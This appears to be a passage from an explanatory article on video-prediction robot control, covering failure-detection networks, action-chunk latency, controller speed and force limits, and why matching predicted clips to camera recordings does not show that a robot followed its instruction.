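The network still misses many failures. Wang and colleagues applied it to about 2,000 simulated episodes and looked at matched runs in which the robot kept to its existing plan regardless of the network's output. The robot failed in 77.8% of the runs where the network had rejected that plan and in 31.6% of those where it had accepted it. The network's AUROC was 0.786, meaning a randomly chosen success would score higher than a randomly chosen failure 78.6% of the time.

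The network is also poorly suited to catching a misread instruction. It learned from demonstrations, successful and failed attempts, and demonstrations that Wang and colleagues had spoiled by swapping actions, reversing the gripper, adding noise or shrinking the movement. They did not deliberately pair good movements with the wrong instructions. On the hardest tasks, removing the instruction from the network's inputs lowered success only from 76.4% to 74.8%, a smaller drop than from removing any other input. The researchers acknowledge that their training examples may not cover the full range of real failures.

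DreamZero uses new camera images in a simpler way, replacing the predicted frames in its memory with real ones without comparing the two or calculating a score. If a piece of bread slips from the gripper, the next prediction starts from an image of bread on the counter, and the robot may try again. This corrects errors about where objects are, but not a wrong plan. When DreamZero picked up the bread before opening the oven, each new image accurately showed bread in the gripper, and the robot stayed stuck.

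### How long a robot moves on one prediction

In January 2026, NEO moved for 5 seconds on each prediction, and by the end of the movement the image used for the prediction was 17 seconds old. If someone had moved a cup in the meantime, NEO would reach for the place where the cup used to be.

DreamZero's action chunks each cover 1.6 seconds of motion. The robot keeps moving while the system computes the next chunk from a newer image, and it usually switches to that chunk before the old one runs out. Even if no new chunk arrived, the image used for the old chunk would be less than 2 seconds old when that chunk ended. A hand moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel 40 centimetres during a full chunk.

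A robot can check its progress more often than it makes a new prediction. With the checking network, the Unitree robot made a new plan about once every 6 seconds, including planning time, but it could abandon a plan partway through. A slow video planner could use the same approach if a much faster system monitors the camera feed while it works. 1X lists faster generation and closed-loop replanning as future work.

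### Limits that ignore the video

Engineers can also build limits on speed, force and position into the robot's controller. These limits apply even when the clip, planner or judge is wrong. If the clip shows a shelf 5 centimetres farther away than it is, a force limit can stop the arm when it hits the shelf. A position limit can keep the hand out of the space above a laptop.

A speed limit also leaves more time and space to react. If a robot moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a constant rate *b*, it stops after travelling

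d = v · t + v² / (2b)

An arm moving at 1 metre per second needs 30 centimetres to stop if its reaction time is 0.1 seconds and it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. At 0.25 metres per second, it needs less than 4 centimetres.

Such limits don't keep the robot on the right task. Lifting a tissue box and tipping a mug of coffee both take little force or speed. A forbidden zone protects the laptop only if someone has defined the zone and the laptop stays inside it. Strict limits can also block useful work, because a robot that can't push hard enough to hurt someone may not be able to open a sticky drawer. These limits are standard on real robots, but none of these studies compares a video policy with and without them, so it is unclear how many mistakes they would prevent.

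### When the robot does exactly what the clip showed

A close match between the predicted clip and the camera recording shows that the prediction was accurate. It can't show that the robot did what the person asked, because the comparison doesn't include the instruction. If the clip shows NEO lifting the tissue box and NEO lifts it, the two match even if the person asked for something else. Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero carries out whatever its predicted video shows, so when it misreads an instruction, the clip and the recording should still often match.

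Relying on such matches can even increase the share of misreadings. Suppose again that 20 of 100 clips show a misreading of the instruction, and that the robot acts on all 100. The misread clips show it lifting the box, which is easy and goes as predicted 90% of the time. The other 80 show it pulling out a tissue, which is harder and goes as predicted 45% of the time. The outcome then matches the clip in 18 misread attempts and 36 correct ones, so misreadings make up 20% of all attempts but 33% of those that match. If a developer kept only the matching attempts as new training data, a third of that data would teach the robot to lift the box instead of pulling out a tissue.

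*World-Coherent Decoding* (Zhang, Ito and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of match to choose among predicted videos. After each movement, the system measures the average squared difference between the predicted and real frames in compressed form. A small network learns to estimate that difference in advance, and the system favours candidates with low estimates. Larger mismatches early in an attempt were associated with more failures, and the method raised success on randomised simulated tasks from 55.8% to 60.9%. The tests on a real arm, which had to hammer an object under coloured light, blur and clutter, were qualitative. The method should help a robot avoid clips with invented objects or impossible motion. But the mismatch does not measure whether a clip showed the requested task, so the method could favour the wrong task if it is easier to predict.

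Checking whether a robot pursued the right goal requires comparing the real outcome with the instruction. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents an open vision-language judge that uses the instruction and ten frames of a real attempt to predict whether the robot succeeded. On 268 new episodes from a robot model it had trained on, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95.2%. On 459 episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, its AUROC was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the general model it was built from, so the extra training did not help there.

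A judge like this avoids the problem of generated video because it evaluates what really happened. However, it could misinterpret the instruction in the same way as the planner, and it can detect a mistake only after the attempt. On a long task, the robot could run the judge after each step. It could then undo some mistakes, such as by putting a tissue box back on the table, but it would be too late to save a laptop from spilled coffee.
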